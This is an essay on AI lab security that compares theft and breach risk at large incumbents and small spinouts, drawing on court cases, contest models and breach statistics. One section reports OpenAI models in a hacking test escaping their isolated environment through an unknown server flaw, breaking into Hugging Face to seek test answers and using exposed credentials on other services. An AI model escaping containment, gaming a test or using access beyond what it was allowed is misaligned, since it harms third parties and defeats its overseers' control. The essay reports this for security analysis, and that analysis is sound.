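At least one colleague knew something odd was happening, because they scanned Ding's badge at the office in the United States on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. According to the indictment, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, this employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. The colleague may have thought it a harmless way to cover for a friend's long trip. Employees of a 43-person lab would be more likely to notice an absence, but they are also more likely to be friends, and a friend may prefer to help. This kind of favour would defeat a two-person rule.

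In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He upheld the theft convictions but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

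If the judge's description is right, a feeble thief took thousands of pages from one of the world's richest companies and kept them secret for a year and a half. A professional spy would presumably have done better. The thief's sentence also may not deter many people, because a successful theft could launch a company.

### A leaver at OpenAI, and the missing small-lab case

OpenAI, which is far smaller than Google, made a similar accusation in October. It told a court that an employee who had joined from Apple and returned there after six months had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. According to the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), some of the transfers took place just after midnight on 2 June, the employee's last day. OpenAI also alleges that he pitched the device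 to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple replied that it could find no confidential OpenAI information. The court has made no findings.

If the accusation is true, OpenAI's experience resembles Google's. OpenAI discovered the transfers through a forensic investigation for a lawsuit that Apple had brought against it, not through its own routine checks. Apple's lawsuit is about departing staff. According to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple says that at least 11 former employees, besides the two it sued in July, kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI.

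The alleged files all concerned hardware (images, manufacturing data, supplier details), which fits a company where staff mainly see their own project. Six months is a short time for colleagues to get to know someone. Blocking staff from sending work files to personal accounts, an ISL3 measure, would probably have helped more than either kind of vetting.

OpenAI is an incumbent, so its case can't show whether a team of 40 would have noticed sooner. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, doesn't help much either, because the ruling concerned what OpenAI knew and did rather than how xAI guarded its files. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees, but in June a judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

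No court appears to have ruled on an insider theft from a lab of fewer than a hundred people. The nearest thing to a case is the unproven allegation that Thinking Machines Lab's technology chief shared information with rivals. Small teams may be more loyal, or there may be no rulings because such labs are few and mostly very new. Small labs may also fail to notice thefts. Google had 19 months of records to search once it became suspicious, and OpenAI could pay for a forensic investigation. A spinout that doesn't log what its researchers copy could lose all its secrets to a departing employee and have no evidence to take to court.

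## Whether a few large labs or many small ones would lose fewer secrets

When researchers leave a lab to found a spinout, the lab keeps its secrets and the spinout starts with some of the same knowledge. How much this raises the total risk of theft depends on how many labs there are, how much their knowledge overlaps, and how thieves divide their efforts among them.

### The case of a single merged project

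Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analysed the most extreme version of a concentrated industry in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies should handle advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Hadshar and Davidson considered merging all Western AGI projects into one, or closing every project except the leader. Either would need the US government's involvement. An industry of three or four incumbents without spinouts would be much less concentrated, so their conclusions apply only in part.

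Merging projects removes some attack surface, because three companies run three separate security systems and a thief can get in through a flaw in any of them. Other attack surface grows with the total number of people and buildings, however many projects they are split between. In a reply to a reader, one author gave the example of a government replacing three labs of 100 staff each with one project of 1,000 staff. That project has one security system to defend instead of three, but more than three times as many people a spy could recruit.

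A merged project would have more money for security than any one of its parts, and probably the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson thought it might draw more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, which would leave it less time to prepare. If an attack came early, the project would not yet have the protections that take longest to build, such as shielded buildings.

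Separate companies could also become better protected. The government could supply strong security to several of them or require it by law, and research could make it cheaper. The authors expected that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder to get them, and they couldn't say which effect was larger. They were a little more confident that merging would keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. Overall, they leaned against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power in one organisation.

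Both main effects of a single national project would be weaker with a few incumbents. Incumbents don't automatically get government protection, and China wouldn't take their existence as a sign that the United States has staked its future on AI. The point about attack surface still applies, but it doesn't clearly favour large labs, because Anthropic's recent hiring alone added as many people as a hundred companies the size of Discovery Loop employ.

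### Equal budgets or equal models

Readers challenged the security argument in comments on the LessWrong version of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project*. One thought the comparison should hold total resources fixed. If a merged project had the same total staff and money as the separate labs, its defenders would have one set of software libraries to check instead of three, so its attack surface should be smaller. The authors replied that a merger would probably bring much more money and staff, as in their example of 1,000 people.

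Another commenter wanted to compare the merged project and the separate labs at equal model capability, because a thief's reward depends on what the stolen model can do. When their models are equally strong, the reward is the same and the merged project is better protected, so it should be safer. The merged project might reach that capability sooner, but that is a separate effect. One author conceded some confusion in their reasoning and changed "incentive" to "motivation" in the essay, but still expected China to try harder against a national project, because creating one would suggest that the United States thought AGI mattered more than anything else.

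It seems more useful to compare spinouts with large labs whose models are equally capable. A weak model makes a spinout a poor target for weight theft, but a spinout that trains a model as strong as an incumbent's will attract the same thieves and have less security to stop them.

A third objection was that several labs together are only as secure as the weakest one. The reply was that each lab needs to be secure enough for the threat it faces, and that the US government could probably bring two to five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5. That would cover today's incumbents and perhaps one or two spinouts, but it would do little for additional labs.

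### How hard a thief would try

A simple model shows how a thief's effort depends on what there is to steal. The thief spends a on the attack, the lab spends d on defence, and the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). If both spend the same amount, it succeeds half the time. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on how rivals divide limited resources among several contests, calls this the Tullock function and describes it as well suited to cybersecurity because each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before. Choi's breach formula has the same form, with a company's use of AI in place of the thief's spending.

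If the secret is worth V to the thief, the expected profit is V × a/(a + d) − a. The thief should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected gain, which happens when

V × d/(a + d)² = 1, or a = √(Vd) − d

With that much effort, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − √(d/V)

and the thief's profit is (√V − √d)². If d is as large as V, the thief does best to leave the lab alone.

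| Value to the thief (V) | Defence (d) | Thief's best effort (a) | Chance of success | Thief's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 400 | 25 | 75 | 75% | 225 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 400 | 225 | 75 | 25% | 25 |

If a lab's secrets become four times as valuable, it has to spend four times as much on defence to bring the risk of theft back to 50 per cent. So defence has to grow as fast as the value of the secrets, and RAND's flat staffing figure for SL4 does not account for this. If the secrets become ten times as valuable while defence stays the same, a thief's chance of success rises from 50 to 84 per cent. An incumbent can therefore be richer and better guarded than it was two years ago and still be more likely to lose its secrets.

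The thief also responds to better defence. If the lab in the table raises d from 25 to 100 and the thief's effort stays at 75, the risk falls from 75 to 43 per cent. But the thief's best reply is to spend 100, so the risk falls only to 50 per cent. The thief's effort peaks at a quarter of the prize V, when d is the same size, and falls if d rises further. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a different formula for success and puts the peak at about 37 per cent of what the gain would justify. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds a related effect when both sides use AI. The more defence a company has installed, the more an attacker gains by investing in AI that wears it down.

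Strong enough defences stop a rational thief from trying. In the 2022 model, this happens when a thief who spent as much as the prize is worth would still expect less than one success. If a secret is worth the cost of 400 attempts, the lab must keep the chance of success below 1 in 400 per attempt, but if it is worth only 100 attempts, a chance below 1 in 100 is enough. This gives a small lab with few secrets an advantage, since it can deter thieves with weaker defences.

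The model treats a thief's dollar and a lab's dollar as equal, which makes the labs look safer than they are when the thief is a state with tools left over from earlier operations. If those tools make each attack dollar twice as effective, the lab needs twice as much defence for the same risk. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes a contest in which whoever spends more wins outright, which may be more accurate than a smooth formula for a single barrier that either holds or fails. Under that rule, a $1 billion state operation would defeat both the small lab's invented $41 million programme and the large lab's $140 million one.

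### Which lab a thief would choose

A thief who can mount only one operation will pick the lab with the highest expected profit. Suppose an incumbent has secrets worth V = 400 and defences of d = 100, while a spinout has V = 100 and d = 25. An attack on either succeeds half the time, but the expected profit is 100 from the incumbent and 25 from the spinout. Even with no defences, the spinout would offer no more profit than the incumbent. The thief will attack the incumbent as long as the spinout's secrets are worth much less.

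This protection disappears if the spinout's founders know the incumbent's most valuable secret. The prize is then 400 at both companies. With d still at 25, the thief targets the spinout, with a 75 per cent chance of success and an expected profit of 225. The weakest-link objection holds only for secrets that several labs share, because a thief can't get a secret that only one lab has by robbing another.

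The top cyber powers can probably mount enough OC4 operations in a year to target every well-funded AI lab. If so, having less valuable secrets protects a spinout only from the few OC5 operations that a state reserves for its highest priorities.

### One lab compared with four

Suppose one large lab has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing all its secrets, which are worth 100. Its expected loss is 10 a year. Now suppose four smaller labs replace it, each with a 5 per cent risk, perhaps because thieves are less interested in them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent.

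If all four labs hold the same secrets, any one theft exposes everything, and the expected loss is 18.5. If each holds a different quarter, a theft exposes only 25, and the expected loss is 5. For cases in between, let s be the share of the value that all four labs know, and let them divide the rest equally. The expected loss is then

18.5 × s + 5 × (1 − s)

which equals the large lab's 10 when s is about 37 per cent. The four small labs lose less than the large one if their common secrets make up less than that share of the value.

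| Yearly risk at each small lab | Expected loss if all four hold the same secrets | Expected loss if each holds a different quarter | Compared with one large lab's loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9.6 | 2.5 | Four labs always lose less |
| 5% | 18.5 | 5 | Four labs lose less if they share under 37% of the value |
| 10% | 34.4 | 10 | Four labs do as well only if they share nothing |
| 20% | 59.0 | 20 | The large lab always loses less |

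The 5 per cent figure favours the small labs, because it gives each of them half the large lab's risk. If weaker defences raise each small lab's risk to 10 per cent or more, four of them can't do better than the large lab, no matter which secrets each one holds.

A commenter on the Forethought essay made up a similar example, in which a thief has a 50 per cent chance of success against one merged project and a 33 per cent chance against each of three separate ones, or a 70 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one of the three. The commenter assumed that the projects had similar capabilities, so losing any one model would be about as bad as losing the merged project's, but admitted this was a bad assumption. If the three held entirely different secrets, the expected loss would be 33 per cent of the secrets' total value, compared with 50 per cent for the merged project.

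Thieves may also have a fixed budget to divide among their targets. Suppose a large lab spends 100 on defence, a thief spends 100 on attacking it, and the attack succeeds half the time. If four small labs spend 25 each and the thief spends 25 on each, every attack still has a 50 per cent chance of success. If the labs hold different secrets, the expected loss is still half the total. If they hold copies of the same secrets, only one of the four attacks has to succeed, and the chance of that is 94 per cent. This example leaves out the fixed costs of security, which would make four budgets of 25 buy less protection than one of 100.

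In practice, an incumbent keeps all its old secrets when a spinout forms, still at a risk of 10 per cent, and the spinout's founders also know some of them. If three spinouts with a 5 per cent risk each start with a different fifth of the incumbent's secrets, the expected loss of the incumbent's secrets rises from 10 to 12.7 per cent. If each spinout knows everything, it rises to 22.8 per cent. Departures can only add to the risk for secrets that already exist. A spinout can reduce the industry's losses only by better protecting later discoveries that the incumbent would otherwise have made.

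The labs' risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since they rent from the same few cloud companies and build on the same open-source software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call attacks through such software a near-universal threat. In the extreme case, one flaw exposes all four labs in the same 5 per cent of years, and no lab is breached in any other year. The expected loss is then 5 whether or not the labs hold the same secrets. Shared suppliers therefore reduce the expected loss from holding copies, but they also make it more likely that labs with different secrets will lose everything at once.

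### How much know-how founders take with them

There seems to be no published measurement of what secrets founders take with them when they leave a large lab, but several cases give some idea. Mira Murati brought about 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines Lab, including John Schulman as chief scientist, according to Verdict. Even if OpenAI had let each of them know only a small part of its methods, twenty people from different teams could probably piece together much more.

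Discovery Loop's quick start also suggests that people take know-how with them when they change labs. According to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), Dean says the company already runs experiments on a scale comparable with much larger organisations, and that its staff are at least ten times as productive as what the team has seen elsewhere. But engineers who have built large computing systems can build new ones quickly without using secrets, and Google published the designs of its File System and Spanner many years ago. The speed is evidence of skill, but it's hard to tell from outside how much it also depended on secret knowledge.

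Departing employees can take compact ideas with them most easily, since a long training pipeline is hard to take without copying files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even an OC1 attacker could exploit, partly because people who leave may not realise that something they know is secret. They recommend confidentiality agreements and exit conversations about what must stay private. These measures may prevent careless talk, but they don't stop a founder from using what they learned at their old lab.

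Knowledge loses value with age, sometimes within weeks and sometimes only after years. If it halves in value every year (an invented rate), what a founder knew is worth about a sixth as much after two and a half years. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), so at that rate the knowledge Safe Superintelligence got from OpenAI has lost most of its value. Discovery Loop's founders left Google only this summer. The extra risk from a spinout is therefore greatest in its first year or so, when its security is also weakest.

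People also move back and bring the spinout's newer knowledge with them, so even a discovery made at the spinout may spread. Verdict reports that Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines, had returned to Meta by October 2025, and that another cofounder, Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026 along with the dismissed technology chief.

Labs can end up with the same knowledge even if no one leaves. Fortune notes that the young Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models competitive with the three leaders' without competing for the same staff. They learned from public research and had ideas of their own. If outsiders can come so close, some of the incumbents' secrets are worth less to a thief than they cost to discover, and a spinout that knows them adds less risk.

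### What the law lets a leaver keep

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor. Companies there have to rely mainly on trade secret law, and the rulings against xAI show the limits of that law. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

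Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the final time in June, reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She ruled that it would be "futile" for xAI to continue, according to The Next Web (2026), so the company can't bring the same claims again. xAI sued one of its former engineers separately.

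The accusations in Apple's case against OpenAI are much more concrete. Apple alleges that a former employee kept a company laptop and used a flaw in its login system to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). Law360 reports that Apple has since called the situation at OpenAI "misappropriation at the organizational level". Downloads leave records that a company can show a judge, unlike training techniques that someone remembers.

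The law therefore protects code and documents from departing employees better than it protects compact ideas, which can be among the most valuable secrets. Even a founder who carefully follows the rules will start a spinout knowing much of what a rival would want to know. The former employer also may not want to sue. Alphabet, for example, now owns part of Discovery Loop and will profit if it succeeds.

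### Whether spinouts work on different things

If spinouts left to pursue ideas their old employers had rejected, most of their new secrets would be their own. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a research team leaves an incumbent to pursue a specific thesis and reach the frontier itself. Radical co-led Discovery Loop's seed round, so it has an interest in presenting such companies as distinctive.

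Even on Radical's account, the differences may not last. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI with an outspoken concern for safety and a strong belief in scaling, which means improving models mainly by enlarging them and their training runs. Five years later, the two companies sell similar models to many of the same customers. Because they started from the same place with the same goal, they probably have many similar training techniques, although outsiders can't compare them. Fortune likewise describes Thinking Machines as one of a wave of labs that aim to build leading general-purpose models, as the incumbents do.

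Palazzolo and Hornstein, in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*, describe other new labs that build world models, which approximate the physics of how people and objects interact and may be useful for robots. World Labs, AMI Labs and Dream Labs are all working on them. Their secrets may differ a good deal from those of a lab that mainly trains language models, but may well resemble one another. A thief who wants to learn how to train a world model could target at least three young companies.

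Much of the engineering is common to all these projects. Any lab that trains a large model needs to keep thousands of chips working together, clean its data and recover from failed runs. Judging from the cases, I think this shared engineering is close to the same-secrets example, while the newer research bets are closer to the different-quarters one. Recent spinouts from the incumbents are probably closer to the same-secrets example, at least until their inherited knowledge goes out of date.

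Model weights need a separate answer. A thief who wants a model that can help make a biological weapon can use either of two labs' weights, even though the files are different. For public safety, labs with equally dangerous models hold the same secret, even if neither learned anything from the other. In the example with a 5 per cent risk at each lab, the chance of losing that secret is 18.5 per cent, not 5. The case for keeping weights at a few labs is therefore strongest for the most capable models. It hardly applies to a spinout whose model is no more dangerous than one that anybody can download.

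### What somebody would have to measure

The share of valuable knowledge that labs have in common is probably the easiest quantity to estimate. Whenever a lab publishes a technique, a trusted outsider could ask the other labs in confidence whether they already used it, and since when. A few dozen answers would show how much the labs' secrets overlap and how long a secret lasts. Comparing spinouts' answers with those of other labs would show whether spinouts know more of the techniques used by their founders' former employers. The survey would miss techniques that nobody publishes, which may be the most valuable.

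To measure how thieves choose their targets, researchers would need intelligence agencies' records of attempts against each lab, along with the lab's size and the strength of its models. If attempts rise in proportion to the value of what a lab holds, its security budget must rise in proportion too. If states try to steal from every lab regardless, being small offers little protection. Agencies don't see every attempt, and they may watch large labs more closely, which would exaggerate the share of attempts aimed at those labs.

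The yearly risk at each lab is the hardest number to get, because some victims never notice a theft. Controlled attacks would partly make up for this. Testers with the same budget could attack labs of different sizes. If a $1 million attempt succeeds half the time, the lab's defence is worth about $1 million in the a/(a + d) formula. Repeating the test with $100,000 and $10 million would show whether the formula fits. Labs that meet RAND's SL3 benchmark already pay for outside attack tests, so they would mainly have to agree on common budgets and let somebody pool the results without naming the companies.

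## What recorded breaches show about the size of the firm

Nobody has published attack tests that compare labs of different sizes, so the closest substitute is the record of past breaches. It includes a great many breaches at companies in general, but very few at AI labs.

### How often firms of each size suffer a breach

The best-known yearly count of breaches comes from Verizon, an American telecoms company. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,625 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The researchers combine their own investigations with cases from outside contributors and describe them all in the same terms. They count an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely got the data.

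In Verizon's data, firms with up to 1,000 employees suffered 7,153 breaches and larger firms suffered 466. So small firms account for 94 per cent of the breaches where the victim's size is known, but the size is unknown in two-thirds of all cases. Small firms also make up 99.9 per cent of American businesses, according to the US Small Business Administration, though it draws the line differently. In the information sector, probably the closest match to AI labs, larger firms account for 23 per cent of the breaches where the size is known. Verizon doesn't divide these counts by the number of firms, so they don't show how likely a firm of either size is to be breached.

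The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the Cyentia Institute, an American firm that studies security data, does make that adjustment. It uses more than 150,000 incidents from 2008 to 2024 that became public through breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests, and it groups firms by revenue. The first column of figures below compares each group's incidents with the number of firms in it. The second gives the chance that a firm has at least one incident in a year, relative to the median firm.

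| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to number of firms | Relative chance of at least one incident a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 77 | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 620 | 3.46 |

The largest firms are about 1,170 times as exposed as the smallest by the first measure, but only about six times by the second. Part of the difference is that a giant company may have dozens of incidents a year, which the second measure treats the same as one. The rest is because the second measure includes only firms already in the researchers' incident database, so it leaves out the many small firms with no recorded incident.

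Anthropic's revenue puts it in the $10 billion to $100 billion group, while a spinout that sells nothing is in the lowest group. By the second measure, Anthropic would be about four times as likely as the spinout to have a recorded incident in a given year. It has 123 times as many staff as Discovery Loop, so its risk per employee would be far lower.

The gap between large and small firms in the yearly chance of an incident has narrowed since 2008. That chance more than doubled for firms with revenue under $100 million and fell by a third for those above $100 billion, or by half according to the study's own summary. The 2020 edition, covered by Claims Journal (2020), put the yearly chance of a breach at about 50 per cent for the 250 largest American firms and 2 per cent for small and mid-sized firms.

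The researchers can't tell from their data why the trends differ. They suggest that criminals may have moved to easier targets, or that large firms' security budgets may have kept up with their growing attack surface. Only the second explanation would support the case for economies of scale, because the first means that criminals attack small firms more than before.

### What a breach costs relative to revenue

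Larger firms lose more money per incident, but a much smaller share of their revenue. For firms with revenue under $100 million, the Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $357,000, and one loss in 20 was above $9.1 million. For firms with revenue above $10 billion, the median was $2.2 million, and one loss in 20 was above $266 million. A firm with $50 million in revenue would therefore lose about 0.7 per cent of its annual revenue in a typical incident and 18 per cent in a very bad one. A firm with $20 billion in revenue would lose about 0.01 per cent and 1.3 per cent.

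Insurance records show a similar pattern. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined 69,683 American cyber insurance claims from incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which about 38,000 had recorded payouts. The median loss was about $38,000 for firms with revenue under $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. The worst 2.5 per cent of losses exceeded 7 per cent of a year's revenue for the smaller firms, while the same threshold was below 2 per cent for the larger ones.

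A research spinout may have no revenue, so it is better to compare a loss with its funding. A loss of $9.1 million is 0.8 per cent of Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion and 4.6 per cent of a $200 million round. Either company would survive it, so the usual warning that one breach can ruin a small business applies much less to a small lab with rich investors.

These studies also leave out the main loss an AI lab would face, which is the value of its stolen weights and insights. Verizon sorts insured losses into payments to the attacker, interrupted business, response and recovery, and liability to others, none of which includes the value of a stolen idea. If a spy copied a training recipe and damaged nothing, the insurer might pay only for the investigation, which typically costs about $25,000. The Cyentia figures likewise cover mostly direct costs. The low figures therefore can't be used to estimate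 a lab's loss L in the Gordon and Loeb model.

### Why the counts mislead

A breach enters these datasets only if somebody notices it and the news gets out. The recorded rate is roughly

true rate × share noticed × share made public

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large firm and a small firm each have a 20 per cent chance of a theft in a given year. The large firm notices 60 per cent of thefts, and 80 per cent of those become public. The small firm notices 20 per cent, and 20 per cent of those become public. The publicly recorded theft rates are then 9.6 per cent and 0.8 per cent, so the large firm looks 12 times as vulnerable even though the real risk is the same.

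Large firms probably notice more breaches because they can pay people to read the logs, and they often have a legal duty to disclose them. Cyentia's researchers attribute the high incident rate of public bodies to stricter disclosure rules than those in the private sector. They also suspect that holding companies look worse because the data count subsidiaries' incidents against the parent. The same would apply to a corporation with a hundred subsidiaries.

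Verizon's figures for small firms show a stronger sign that cases are missing. To the nearest per cent, outsiders seeking money committed all of the breaches at small firms, whereas espionage was a motive in 13 per cent of breaches overall. It's hard to believe that spies never steal from small firms. A ransomware gang, which locks up a company's files or threatens to publish them, has to contact its victim to get paid, while a spy does better if the victim never finds out. Of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew, 96 per cent were small. The recorded breaches at small firms are therefore mainly extortion, and they provide little evidence of how often thieves succeed without being noticed.

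Small firms rarely appear in the Verizon report for an attack that failed to get any data. About 99 per cent of their recorded incidents were confirmed breaches, compared with 88 per cent at larger firms. In an appendix, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat the report's percentages as probabilities, because it excludes attacks that failed or that nobody noticed.

The insurance data have a different bias. Verizon drops claims where the loss was below the deductible, the part the policyholder pays. Large firms usually have larger deductibles, so Verizon leaves out more of their minor incidents and their median loss looks higher than it is.

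Breach data is biased in both directions, so it is hard to say how much safer or riskier a large firm is. There is better evidence that being small doesn't keep criminals away, since many of them attack any firm with an unpatched system. But a lab worried about a foreign intelligence service can learn little from databases full of ransomware attacks.

### Outside intrusions and leaks at AI companies

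Excluding thefts by employees, five cases are documented well enough to compare, and no lab is known to have lost its model weights in any of them.

| Company and rough size at the time | Way in | What outsiders got | Time until somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026, hundreds of staff | A malicious dataset that ran code on a server | Some internal datasets and service credentials | Days, through its own monitoring |
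| OpenAI, early 2023, hundreds of staff | Internal messaging system; how the hacker got in is not public | Details of AI designs from staff discussions | Not public |
| Anthropic, March 2026, thousands of staff | A wrong setting in the system that runs its website | Access to nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Not public; a journalist told the company |
| Anthropic, March 2026, thousands of staff | A debugging file in a public software package | Source code of Claude Code | Not public; an outside researcher found it |
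| Anthropic, April 2026, thousands of staff | An access key that suppliers' contractors obtained through a flaw | Use of restricted models, including Mythos Preview | Several weeks, after an outsider's tip |

The OpenAI intrusion is the only one of the five in which an outsider is known to have taken algorithmic insights. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a *New York Times* report, the hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

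OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 that a hacker had stolen details about the design of the company's technology. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person took design secrets without a state's resources. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, after two people described it to the New York Times.

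Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished assets linked to Anthropic's blog were open to anyone. They included details of an unreleased model and of a private event for chief executives. Anthropic closed public access after *Fortune* told it about the problem, and blamed "human error" in setting up the system.

Five days later, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in a public software library. Developers usually compress a program before releasing it, but Anthropic had accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that turns the compressed program back into readable code. Within hours other people had copied the code to several public sites, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic called it a packaging error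 and "not a security breach". Under Verizon's definition it would be a breach, because unauthorised people obtained the data. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code For The Second Time In A Year*, points to an earlier leak of the same kind.

Errors account for two of the five cases, but only 8 per cent of breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). AI companies may be unusually careless, or the public may hear about a larger share of their errors than of the hacks against them. Anyone can find a file that a company leaves on the open internet, but usually only the victim can detect a hacker inside its network.

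In all three Anthropic cases, an outsider discovered the problem. This is some evidence against the idea that a large lab notices more, although leaks that Anthropic found and closed itself would probably never have become public.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can share, and is much smaller than OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The isolated test environment let the models install software packages only through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

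Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring after the attacker had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

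OpenAI was far richer than its victim, but its containment failed because of a flaw in another company's product. Hugging Face did much of the cleanup, and OpenAI would not count that expense as its own loss in the Gordon and Loeb model. OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. As large labs run more dangerous tests, small companies' security depends more on how well those labs contain them.

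### What a bigger budget would have prevented

More money would probably have helped Hugging Face most. After the intrusion, the company improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Even a small company can hire an outside service to provide this. A faster response might have stopped the attacker before it spread so far, though the company would still have had to fix the flaws that let it in.

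Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. An incumbent could have used its own strongest model without outside permission. A spinout could run an open model as Hugging Face did, if it prepared in advance.

More money would have made little difference to Anthropic's March leaks. A company can cheaply set up one automatic check that refuses to publish a package containing a source map, and another that looks for internal files on the open internet. Anthropic had billions of dollars and, if NDTV's headline is right, had recently made the same mistake. Its later rating near SL3 did not depend on whether staff had configured a website correctly. The company began a campaign to harden its defences in early April, days after the leaks, though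 they may not have been the reason.

Having products on sale did matter, because each software release can expose something secret. If the chance were 0.5 per cent per release (an invented figure), a company that made 100 releases a year would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak that year, and a company that made two would have a 1 per cent chance. The leaked version of Claude Code was number 2.1.88, so Anthropic had evidently made many releases. A research lab with nothing on sale would not have published the package, although it could have misconfigured its website in the same way.

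The contractors were able to use Mythos Preview because its developer had many suppliers. This fits the Cyentia Institute's finding that attackers who come in through a trusted outside firm disproportionately hit larger organisations. But in Verizon's data, third parties played a part in 55 per cent of small firms' breaches, compared with 48 per cent of all breaches. Verizon's category seems to be broader than Cyentia's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

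Nobody outside OpenAI can say what would have prevented the 2023 intrusion, because they don't know how the hacker got in. The loss would have been smaller if fewer people had been able to read the technical discussions, and restricting access in this way is an inexpensive ISL2 measure. OpenAI then had a few hundred employees and very valuable ideas, so it was more like a successful spinout than like OpenAI today. Of the five cases, this is the best warning for new labs, because a company of that size lost design details to what it believed was one private hacker.

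### Why five cases can't settle the question

No outside intrusion or accidental leak at Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Ineffable or Discovery Loop appears to have become public. Four of the five cases in the table happened at incumbents, but this is not good evidence that small labs protect secrets better, because the incumbents have existed longer.

Since the start of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have operated for a combined total of about 12 years, and the four spinouts for about six. If every lab ran the same risk each year, each incident would have a two-thirds chance of happening at one of the three incumbents. The probability that all four recorded incidents did would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent, which is far too high to rule out equal risk. The incidents also aren't independent, since three of them happened at one fast-growing company within a few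 weeks. If those three count as a single episode, the probability rises to 44 per cent.

The spinouts' clean record is weak evidence on its own. With a 30 per cent chance of an incident each year, they would still have a 12 per cent chance of going six years without one. If only half of incidents became public, the chance of a clean public record over those six years would be 38 per cent.

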